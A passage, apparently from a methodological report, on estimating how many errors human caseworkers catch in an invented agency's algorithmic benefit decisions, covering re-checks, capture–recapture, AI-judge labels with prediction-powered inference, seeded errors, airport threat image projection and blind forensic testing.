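Even if the agency knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would still vary from sample to sample. Among 60,400 acceptances, it would expect 327 apparent errors, give or take 18, and would have to estimate the 25 real ones by subtracting the expected number of false alarms. It would need about 13 times as many re-checks to match the precision it would get from infallible re-checkers.

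*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) includes a small medical example that shows the same weakness at a much higher prevalence. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so an ordinary 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the validation study estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

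The denominator of the formula, *α* + *β* − 1, is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting *J* before relying on a correction, because the variance grows as 1/*J*² and a corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw one. This is good advice where errors are common, but at low prevalence a high *J* does not guarantee a useful correction. The agency's re-checkers have a *J* of 0.995, and their correction is still useless. The agency should therefore also compare the expected number of false alarms with the expected number of real errors.

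Using error rates measured on other cases is riskier still. Fiedler tested AI models as judges of other models' answers to exam questions. One judge had a *J* of 0.18 on one model's biology answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models' biology scores could make the worse model look better, with an interval that made the wrong ranking look conclusive. The agency would make a similar mistake if it measured the false alarm rate among overrides, where cases tend to be disputable, and applied it to acceptances. Correcting for a false alarm rate of 1% would turn the 400 misses into a large negative number.

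The correction also works with unequal sampling rates. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, multiplies each case's sampling weight by (*y* + *β* − 1)/(*α* + *β* − 1), where *y* is 1 if the human moderator declares a violation and 0 otherwise. For the agency's re-checkers, this multiplier is 1 for an apparent error and about −0.005 for an apparently sound case, and the many small negative values cancel the false alarms on average. In the low-risk band described earlier, 24,200 re-checks would yield about 124 apparent errors, only three of them real. After weighting, the apparent errors would add up to roughly 4,770 misses and the negative values would subtract roughly 4,650, leaving 120. This estimate is correct on average, but it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers.

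### A second re-check of apparent errors

The usual way to remove false alarms is to have a second person independently examine each case that a re-checker declares a serious error. The case counts as a serious error only if both agree. In the two-pool design, re-checkers would declare about 570 errors in the first round, so the second round would cost about $68,000, less than 1% of the $8.1 million the study already costs.

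If the second re-checker also raises false alarms in 0.5% of sound cases, independently of the first, only about 25 of the 4,900 false misses in the accepted pile would remain. The measured capture rate would be 59%, very close to the true rate.

The two re-checkers are unlikely to err independently. A sound case that misled the first probably has something confusing about it, such as an ambiguous letter from an employer, that could also mislead the second. If the second re-checker confirmed 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.5%, about 490 false misses would remain and the measured rate would be 41%. The second re-checker should therefore not see the first one's reasoning, and preferably should not know that the first found an error. To hide this, the agency can mix in an equal number of cases that the first re-checker called sound. This doubles the cost of the second round to about $136,000,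 still under 2% of the study's budget.

The first re-checker may pass a real error as sound, in which case nobody looks at it again, and the second may reject a real error that the first identified. If each re-checker independently recognises 95% of the errors that reviewers caught and 80% of those they missed, 90% of the caught errors remain in the count after both rounds, but only 64% of the missed ones. With a true capture rate of 60% and no false alarms, the measured rate is 64% after one re-check and 68% after two. Re-checking therefore corrects a figure that was much too low but leaves it somewhat too high.

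A third re-checker can settle disagreements. In the same example, this would cost about $42,000 more and keep 77% of the missed errors in the count instead of 64%, but it would leave about 49 false misses in the accepted pile instead of 25. Again setting false alarms aside, the measured rate would fall back to 65%.

None of this recovers errors that the first re-checker overlooked. About five of the 25 real misses in the sample would be among some 60,000 apparently sound cases, and re-checking 1,000 of those cases again would have only an 8% chance of finding any of the five. Planting cases with known errors among the re-checks is a cheaper way to measure how many errors the re-checkers overlook.

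### Capture–recapture with two reviewers

Capture–recapture avoids searching the accepted pile altogether. It comes from the study of animal populations: biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries the mark. For errors, two reviewers examine the same cases independently. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and both find *m* of the same ones, then

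estimated total errors = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 75. Together the reviewers found 70 different errors, so both missed an estimated five. The first reviewer's estimated capture rate is 60/75, or 80%. The same rate comes from dividing the 40 shared errors by the 50 that the second reviewer found.

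The agency could save money by having two caseworkers each review the same 100,000 randomly chosen cases, then re-checking only the cases that at least one of them overrode. At an override rate of 2%, that means 2,000 to 4,000 re-checks, or $240,000 to $480,000, plus the cost of the second review. Re-checking all 100,000 cases would cost $12 million. The agency still needs these re-checks, because cases the algorithm got right but only one reviewer overrode would increase *a* or *b* but not *m*, and so inflate the estimated total.

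The method underestimates the total number of errors when the same errors are hard for both reviewers. Suppose there are 100 errors, and 25 of them depend on a document that neither reviewer can see. Among the other 75, the first reviewer still finds 60 and the second finds 50, with 40 found by both. The formula still gives a total of 75, so the first reviewer's capture rate appears to be 80% when it is 60%. The usual standard error for the estimated total is about 3, so the confidence interval would exclude the true total of 100. Reviewing more cases would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

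Hard errors don't have to be invisible to cause this. Let each reviewer catch 90% of 50 easy errors and 30% of 50 hard ones. Each finds 60 on average, and both find the same 45, because 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 and 50 × 0.3² = 4.5. The estimated total is 3,600/45, or 80, and the capture rate appears to be 75% instead of 60%. In general, if the two reviewers' average chances of catching an error are *u* and *v*, and the covariance between their chances from one error to the next is *k*, then

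estimated total ≈ true total × *uv* / (*uv* + *k*)

Here *uv* is 0.36 and *k* is 0.09, so the estimate is 80% of the true total. If the reviewers had opposite strengths, *k* would be negative and the estimated total would be too high. But caseworkers who have the same training and work from the same files are much more likely to share weaknesses.

The three counts don't show how large *k* is, because they leave out the errors that both reviewers missed. Capture–recapture appears to escape the impossibility result of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari only because it assumes how the reviewers' misses are related. The agency can still use the estimate as a warning. If a caseworker's estimated capture rate is 50%, and shared weaknesses are the more likely problem, the true rate is probably lower.

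### Combining AI labels with human re-checks

Another way to save money is to have a language model label every case. Researchers call such a model an AI judge, or LLM-as-a-judge. Its labels are cheap but unreliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists errors that depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the model's knowledge. Several methods therefore use the labels only to aid human judgement.

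The simplest is prediction-powered inference. The agency has the AI label every case, re-checks a random subset by hand, and corrects the AI's average by the difference it measures in that subset:

estimate = AI's average over all cases + average of (human label − AI label) in the subset

Suppose the AI flags 5,000 of the 980,000 acceptances as serious errors, and 300 of those flags are right. The agency re-checks a random one in 20 acceptances, or 49,000. Typically, the AI has flagged 250 of these, while people find 20 serious errors. The AI's count is therefore too high by 230 in the subset, which scales up to 4,600 across all the acceptances, so the estimated number of serious errors is 5,000 − 4,600 = 400. This estimate is right on average however bad the AI is, provided that the subset is random and the re-checks are correct.

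Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, published in May, uses a more general version called the doubly robust estimator. For each case, let *f* be the chance that a person would find a serious error, predicted from the AI's label. Let *π* be the chance that the case goes to a person, and *y* what the person finds (1 for a serious error, 0 for none). The estimate is the average, over all cases, of

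*f* + (*δ*/*π*)(*y* − *f*)

where *δ* is 1 for cases that a person re-checks and 0 for the rest. A case that nobody re-checks contributes its prediction. A case with a predicted chance of 6% and a one-in-ten chance of a re-check contributes 0.06 + 10 × 0.94 = 9.46 if the person finds a serious error, and 0.06 − 10 × 0.06 = −0.54 if not. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The agency sets the selection chances itself, so it does not depend on the AI.

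Kim also works out how many human reviews such a study needs. Let *n*\* be the number it would need without AI, *N* the number of cases the AI labels, and *R*² the squared correlation between the human results and the predictions. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give

human reviews = *n*\* × (1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n*\*/*N*)

If a study would need 200 human reviews without AI labels (*n*\* = 200) and *R*² is 0.7, having an AI label 2,000 cases reduces the number of human reviews to 65. Having it label only 400 reduces the number to 93. More AI labels can't reduce it below *n*\* × (1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example. If *n*\* is 100 and *R*² is 0.1, doubling the AI labels from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews only from 95 to 92.

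When the AI predicts some kinds of case better than others, people should review more of those it predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 cases fall into two equal groups with *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The best division takes 33 human reviews from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. A poor division needs 195 for the same precision. The gain over reviewing both groups at the same rate is usually modest, at most about 13% in the comparisons. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also combines AI labels with unequal rates of human coding, but it takes the number of human reviews as given, whereas Kim calculates the number needed.

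For rare errors, *R*² is likely to be very small. It is then approximately the AI's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, the share of its flags that are right. The agency's AI finds 300 of 400 misses, a sensitivity of 75%, but only 6% of its flags are right, so *R*² is about 0.045. Using this AI would reduce the re-checks of acceptances from 60,400 to about 57,900. An *R*² of 0.7 would reduce them to about 18,900, but would require, for example, a sensitivity and precision of about 84% each, which allows about 64 false alarms in 979,600 sound cases.

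The same AI labels would save far more re-checks if the agency used them as a risk score for choosing cases. If it sampled flagged acceptances at a higher rate than the others, the whole study, including overrides, would need about 24,600 re-checks instead of 67,000. But the study would find only about two of the misses that the AI had not flagged, so the estimate would have the weakness described earlier for low-risk bands.

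The agency also has to guess *R*² in advance. Kim suggests a pilot study and warns that an overestimate will leave the main study with too few human reviews. About two-thirds of the time, a pilot of 1,000 random acceptances would contain no real misses, so it could not measure *R*². A cautious agency would plan for a value near zero.

Kim assumes that the human ratings are correct. If re-checkers raise false alarms in 0.5% of sound cases, the method will correct the AI's count to about 5,300 misses, the number the re-checkers would have reported, including their false alarms. Second re-checks are therefore needed with or without AI.

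### What a judge no better than the system can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, its labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many cases it labels.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This limit applies when the verdicts are yes-or-no, the cases are chosen at random, and the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the cases. The second step shows that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's outputs, so the factor is then at most two.

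A judge that called every accepted decision sound would be right 99.96% of the time but save nothing, because its verdict would be the same for errors and sound decisions. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that no rate of agreement below 100% guarantees any saving.

Only 0.04% of the agency's accepted decisions contain a serious error, so an AI judge must be wrong less often than that to cut the re-checks by more than half. The AI in the example makes 4,800 mistakes on the accepted decisions (4,700 false alarms and 100 overlooked errors), while the decisions themselves contain 400 serious errors. To reduce the re-checks of acceptances tenfold, an AI would have to find all 400 errors and raise no more than about 44 false alarms.

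Dorner and colleagues tested the limit using a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot conversations. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible saving was often well below a factor of two, and it stayed below two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have overtaken them, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so improving both does not remove it.

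A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such accuracy is possible where checking a decision is easier than making it, or where the judge has information that the system lacked, such as tax records that arrived after the agency decided the claim. Sampling cases at unequal rates also avoids the theorem's limit, which applies to random samples, but the 1/(1 − *ρ*²) bound still holds within each stratum. The theorem also applies to cheap human labels, such as those of a junior re-checker whose work a senior one samples.

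### Errors that everyone shares

The algorithm, the caseworker, the AI judge and the re-checker may all work from the same file. If it contains an out-of-date income figure, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

If the AI judge makes the same mistakes as the algorithm and the caseworker, but the human re-checker does not, prediction-powered inference still gives the right answer on average. However, it saves less re-checking, because the AI misses the cases the agency is looking for.

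A method without random re-checks of acceptances has no such protection. Suppose the AI recognises 90% of the errors that caseworkers caught and 25% of those they missed. An agency that tested it only on overrides would believe that it finds 90% of all errors. The AI would find 100 of the 400 misses. Even after people removed every false alarm, the agency would divide 100 by 0.9, estimate 111 misses, and report a capture rate of 84%. Using the AI as the second reviewer in capture–recapture would also fail, because it tends to miss what the caseworker misses.

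An AI judge from a different developer may still have similar biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that studies of several families of AI models report biases in the same directions, though it calls this evidence suggestive and its own experiments used only one family.

When the AI and a person disagree, the agency should not presume that the person is right. Grossman's *Selected publications* describes a study of 401,960 emails that a senior archivist had reviewed. A later adjudication, done without knowledge of the earlier decisions, suggested that software-assisted review could have found a similar share of the relevant messages with fewer wrong selections. Some apparent software errors may have been documents that the archivist had missed. The agency can send such disagreements to a second re-checker who doesn't know which verdict came from the AI. But if it examines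 only disagreements, it will miss every case where the AI and the person made the same error.

Mistakes that the re-checker shares with the original reviewer do the most damage, because every method in this section treats the final human verdict as the truth. Suppose the files reveal 1,000 serious errors, of which reviewers catch 600, and another 200 can't be detected from the files. The true capture rate is 600 out of 1,200, or 50%, but even a perfectly executed study would report 60%.

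The agency can find these errors only with evidence from outside the file, such as a call to the claimant or an employer's payroll record. If there were 200 hidden errors among 980,000 cases and the agency gathered such evidence for 1,000 random acceptances, the sample would contain no hidden errors about 82% of the time. To count hidden errors in the capture rate, the agency would have to gather outside evidence in every re-check, which would make each re-check more expensive.

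## Planting known errors in the review queue

At the invented agency, finding one missed error takes about 2,450 re-checks of accepted decisions, and some errors that re-checkers report will be false alarms. The agency can avoid this search by placing cases with known errors, called seeded cases, in the review queue and checking whether caseworkers catch the errors.

Every seeded case contains a serious error, so the required sample size doesn't depend on how rare such errors are. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the agency needs 93 seeded cases, compared with 93,000 cases in a plain random sample. If each caseworker receives five seeded cases and the design effect is 1.4, the agency needs 130 seeded cases. If each seeded case took ten hours to prepare and handle, at $60 an hour, 130 of them would cost $78,000.

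Seeding errors also reduces the sample needed for larger studies by a factor of a thousand. Comparing two review procedures would take 706 seeded cases instead of 706,000 ordinary ones, and estimating separate capture rates for five benefit types would take 465 in total. The agency could plant 93 errors in disability claims, which produce only 50 real errors a year in the earlier example.

False alarms also distort the measured capture rate much less, because nobody has to pick 400 errors out of 980,000 accepted decisions. If 13 of the 130 seeds were not serious errors, and caseworkers rightly left all 13 alone, the measured rate would be 54% instead of 60%. A false-alarm rate of only 0.5% among the accepted decisions reduced it to 12%.

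The capture rate for planted errors also lets the agency estimate from the override log how many real errors caseworkers missed. If caseworkers catch 60% of planted errors, the 600 real errors they caught imply a total of about 600 / 0.6 = 1,000, so they missed about 400. With a margin of 10 points on the capture rate, the number missed is between about 257 and 600. This estimate is consistent with Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof that overrides alone put no useful limit on the misses, because it also assumes that caseworkers catch planted errors as often as real ones.

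### Preparing, inserting and withdrawing a case

The best seeds are decisions that appeals, audits or earlier re-checks have already shown to be seriously wrong. The agency can also take an old claim whose right outcome is certain and attach a wrong algorithmic decision, such as a refusal that treats a one-off payment as monthly income. Two re-checkers should independently confirm that each case meets the definition of a serious error. Their checks take four of the ten hours needed for each case and cost $31,200 for 130 cases.

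The planted case must then look like a new one. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted old mammograms into the daily work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They gave each one a fictitious name, requisition number and date of birth within the patient's true birth year. A benefits agency would also have to move every date in the file forward, because a caseworker would notice two-year-old rates in a new claim.

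The agency inserts the planted cases at random times and assigns them to random caseworkers. Caseworkers may know that the agency plants errors, but they should not know when. Some caseworkers will try to contact the claimant or an employer, so somebody has to be ready to answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center handles the same problem when it sends fake evidence to its own analysts. Its quality staff file the request in the name of a real police officer and tell the officer about it, so that a call from the laboratory doesn't expose the test.

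When the caseworker finishes, the agency records both the action and the resulting decision, because a caseworker who corrects a misspelt address but leaves the wrongful refusal in place has overridden something without catching the error. The agency should decide in advance how to count partial corrections and referrals to a supervisor. Results arrive over months, so it also needs a rule for when to stop the test.

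Finally, the agency must withdraw the planted case before a letter or payment goes out, and keep it out of official statistics and any data used to retrain the algorithm. In the mammogram study, the researchers blocked the planted cases from official interpretation. A radiologist learned that a case was planted only when trying to file a final abnormal report.

It is worth planting some sound decisions as well. Evans and colleagues inserted 50 normal mammograms along with 50 that showed cancer. Caseworkers at the agency override about 1.9% of decisions that contain no serious error (19,400 of 999,000). If they overrode 10% of the planted sound decisions, they could probably tell which files were planted.

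### Threat images in airport X-rays

Many airports use threat image projection to plant fake threats in their baggage checks. The X-ray machine superimposes a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife on the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

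Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines were set to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the agency would plant 29,000 errors a year alongside its 1,000 real ones.

The researchers wanted to know how many events it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from the luck of which images each one received. To estimate it, they split each screener's events into two comparable halves, correlated the scores from the two halves across all screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times with different random splits. Reliability rose with the number of events as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.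 If a single event has a reliability of *ρ*, then for *n* events

reliability = *nρ* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the same intraclass correlation that determines the design effect. Larger real differences between reviewers take fewer seeds to detect. The table gives the number of events per person at the airport in the first and last half-years of the study, and the number the agency would need if *ρ* were 0.1, as in the earlier examples.

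| Reliability | Airport, first half-year | Airport, eighth half-year | Agency, *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 81 |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. Screeners saw an average of 345 projected images per half-year, and in the last half-year no screener saw as many as 728.

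These requirements apply to scoring individual caseworkers. An agency that only wants its overall capture rate needs 130 seeds in total, not 130 per caseworker. Even when a ranking of caseworkers is reliable, each person's own rate can be very uncertain. If a caseworker catches 60% of 21 seeds, the margin of error on that rate is about 21 percentage points.

The airport figures imply a *ρ* of about 0.024 in the first half-year and 0.012 in the eighth. If caseworkers differed that little, the agency could give each of them five seeds and would need only about 102 seeds in total instead of 130. But airport screeners have all passed the same selection and certification, so the agency shouldn't count on its caseworkers being that similar.

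While screeners detected fewer than 90% of the images on average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 events per screener. It later took more because the average hit rate rose and scores bunched near the top. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, and each threat item appeared in four images, from different angles. An average screener would therefore see every item more than once a year, while the airport replaced as little as 10% of the images annually. Caseworkers would also come to recognise a frequently used seed and might describe it to colleagues, so the agency should use each one only a few times.

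Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well screeners detect real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests of about 470 screeners. In a covert test, an auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. The screeners found the item 79% of the time. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's hit rate on projected images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Test difficulty mattered far more. The odds of passing a test rated 3 for complexity were about an eighth of the odds for a test rated 1.

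The evidence from other airports is less consistent. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of projected-image scores with covert tests that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. Their own result is based on more tests and supports using the scores to compare screeners or track performance over time.

Screeners detected projected images more often than real items in covert tests, so their score on projected images should not be read as a capture rate. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats. In an earlier study they cite, screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Even the 79% from covert tests depends on which items the airport chose and where the auditors hid them.

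Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of items that represent what screeners must detect. According to Buser and colleagues' account of that work, screeners' scores were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage. This may be because the checked-baggage system showed complete X-rays of bags that already contained a threat, which staff could inspect in advance and discard if they looked wrong, while the cabin system inserted a threat at a random position in whatever bag came next. This is a reason for the agency to plant whole claims that somebody has read through, instead of altering live ones automatically.

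### How the rarity of errors affects detection

A caseworker who meets a serious error once in a thousand cases may search less thoroughly than one who expects an error in every other case. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the effect in searches for driving hazards and in readings of baggage X-rays and mammograms.

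Serious errors at the agency are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Their success depended on how rare each kind was, not just on how rare illegal items were overall. If the agency's 1,000 serious errors fell equally into ten kinds, a caseworker would see each kind once in 10,000 decisions. Reading a benefit claim differs from searching a picture, though, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

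The mammogram study tested radiologists during their real work. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added their 100 cases to the queue, where one of 14 radiologists read each case once. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

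| | Routine work | Dense test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In routine work, radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the dense test, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists could therefore see most of the cancers that the practice had missed.

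Rarity may not account for the whole difference, because the settings differed in other ways. Radiologists in the dense test knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people who know they are being tested may concentrate harder. The routine capture rate of 70% is also imprecise, because it is based on only 50 cancers, and its Wilson interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

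A dense test measures whether reviewers can recognise an error when they expect to find one, while the capture rate measures whether they do so during an ordinary day. If the odds of catching an error at the agency changed by the same factor as in the mammogram study, a dense test would show a capture rate of more than 80% when the true rate was 60%. Still, the two measurements together help explain a low capture rate. Caseworkers who do badly on both probably lack training or information. Those who do well on the dense test but badly in the queue can recognise errors, so the agency should look at their workload and attention.

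In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A test in which half the cases contain an error would hide much of that problem, because reviewers' minds would have less opportunity to wander.

Planting too many errors in the real queue has a similar effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T, and told the students after each one where the T had been. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in that block.

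A follow-up experiment used two kinds of target and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. People detected a kind of target better when more of the extra displays contained it. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays worked by making that kind of target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. If the agency planted mostly income errors, caseworkers might become better at finding income errors but no better at finding wrong addresses. The seeded capture rate would then rise much more than the capture rate for real errors.

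Any improvement in detection from planting known errors may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report targets that weren't there.

To measure how often reviewers catch serious errors, the agency should spread the planted errors out over time. Planting 130 over a year would raise the share of cases with a serious error from 0.100% to 0.113%, a change no caseworker would notice. If the agency planted all 130 in one week, that week's share would rise to nearly 0.8%.

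### Experiments with planted AI errors

Mammogram and baggage screeners look for threats that nobody put there on purpose or that somebody tried to hide, while a caseworker reviews an answer the algorithm has already proposed. Two experiments from 2026 planted errors in such answers.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and explanations for the same videos, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced 34 of the AI's 120 scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not say they had planted errors.

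If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the scores the AI had got right. Larger errors were easier to notice.

| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The test had wrong scores in 28% of places, so the low catch rate is not due to rarity. The table also shows how much a seeding study's result depends on which errors are planted. Dong and colleagues would have reported a catch rate nearly twice as high with four-point errors alone as with two-point errors alone.

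The study illustrates how hard it is to make valid seeds. Eight of the 34 planted errors turned out to be unusable, because the experts disagreed about the right score or finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. The reported 44% covers only the other 26. Excluding doubtful errors makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes hard-to-catch errors, which real systems also make.

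Experts revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own rating. Leaving the rating alone may have been the right response, because each expert had already recorded it before seeing the AI's score. At the agency, however, the algorithm's decision takes effect unless the caseworker changes it, so an error that a caseworker notices but leaves in place still counts as missed. The agency could measure how often this happens by adding a box where caseworkers record doubts.

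For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposed mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they attributed it to a colleague or to an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

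| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | AI label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect of half a point in either direction.

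These figures are average distances from the fair mark, so they don't show how many teachers caught the error. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it at 5, three points from the fair mark, or that every teacher moved it halfway. But the experiment shows that people may treat the same error differently depending on its direction and apparent source. The agency should plant wrongful awards as well as wrongful refusals if its definition of a serious error covers both, and every planted case should carry the algorithm's usual label and layout.

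Goulas and colleagues also tried to make the errors realistic. Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist designed the exercises, and the team compared the planted errors with mistakes ChatGPT-4o made when marking the same work. Because each teacher saw only one case, no individual could dominate the results. The agency can do the same by giving 93 caseworkers one seed each, and it would then not need the extra 37 seeds.

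### Blind tests in a forensic laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories must test their analysts' proficiency, usually with samples the analysts know are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that these open tests don't resemble routine casework in packaging, paperwork or distribution, and may inflate accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both open and disguised tests. Analysts made more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

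In 2015 the Houston laboratory began disguising its tests of analysts as real cases. Its quality division buys blood with a known alcohol content, mixes drug standards with other powders, or leaves a volunteer's fingerprints on a tool. It then submits the item through the police property room under an invented name. From September 2015 to December 2018 it submitted 973 test cases, and analysts completed 901. By 2018 it aimed to submit test cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework, or about 70 a month in all.

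Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 planted cases (5.7%) as tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. In response, the quality staff wrote with their other hand and obtained real drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy.

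A caseworker who recognises a planted case will presumably correct it, which inflates the measured capture rate. If caseworkers at the agency recognised 5.7% of planted cases and caught 60% of the rest, the measured rate would be 62%. In the drugs section, analysts recognised about 11%, which would raise the measured rate to 64%. The agency can exclude recognised cases if caseworkers report them. Houston gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for a correct report and charges them a dollar for a wrong one, although Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

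Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily by the laboratory's criteria. This is good evidence against frequent gross errors, but some of the criteria were lenient. For example, when an analyst developed no fingerprints from an item, the case still counted as satisfactory if the analyst had followed the right sequence of techniques. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a box ticked to request fingerprint work. The laboratory added another check to its procedure but still counted the case as satisfactory. An agency with equally lenient rules could report a capture rate of 100% even if its caseworkers missed some of what they should have corrected.

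All 381 toxicology cases were satisfactory under strict rules, but by the rule of three, this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.8%.

Supplies for the programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for toxicology. The laboratory spent about $28,000 that year on open tests from outside vendors. Staff time costs more. Five people in the quality division share the work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for a programme like theirs. At the agency's rate of $60 an hour, two people working 2,000 hours each would cost $240,000 a year. But the Houston programme produces several hundred tests a year across six disciplines, and the agency needs only 130 seeds for a single estimate.

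### Mystery shopping in the ICO's audit toolkit

*Human review*, part of the AI audit toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, includes a similar method under "Options to consider". To ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful, it suggests mystery shopping exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI".

The wording is ambiguous. Read literally, the exercise begins after the reviewer has disagreed with the algorithm, and tests whether the reviewer keeps to that judgement when given misleading information. A seeded case tests whether the reviewer disagrees in the first place. Both tests are useful, because a caseworker who catches an error and then backs down has not corrected it.

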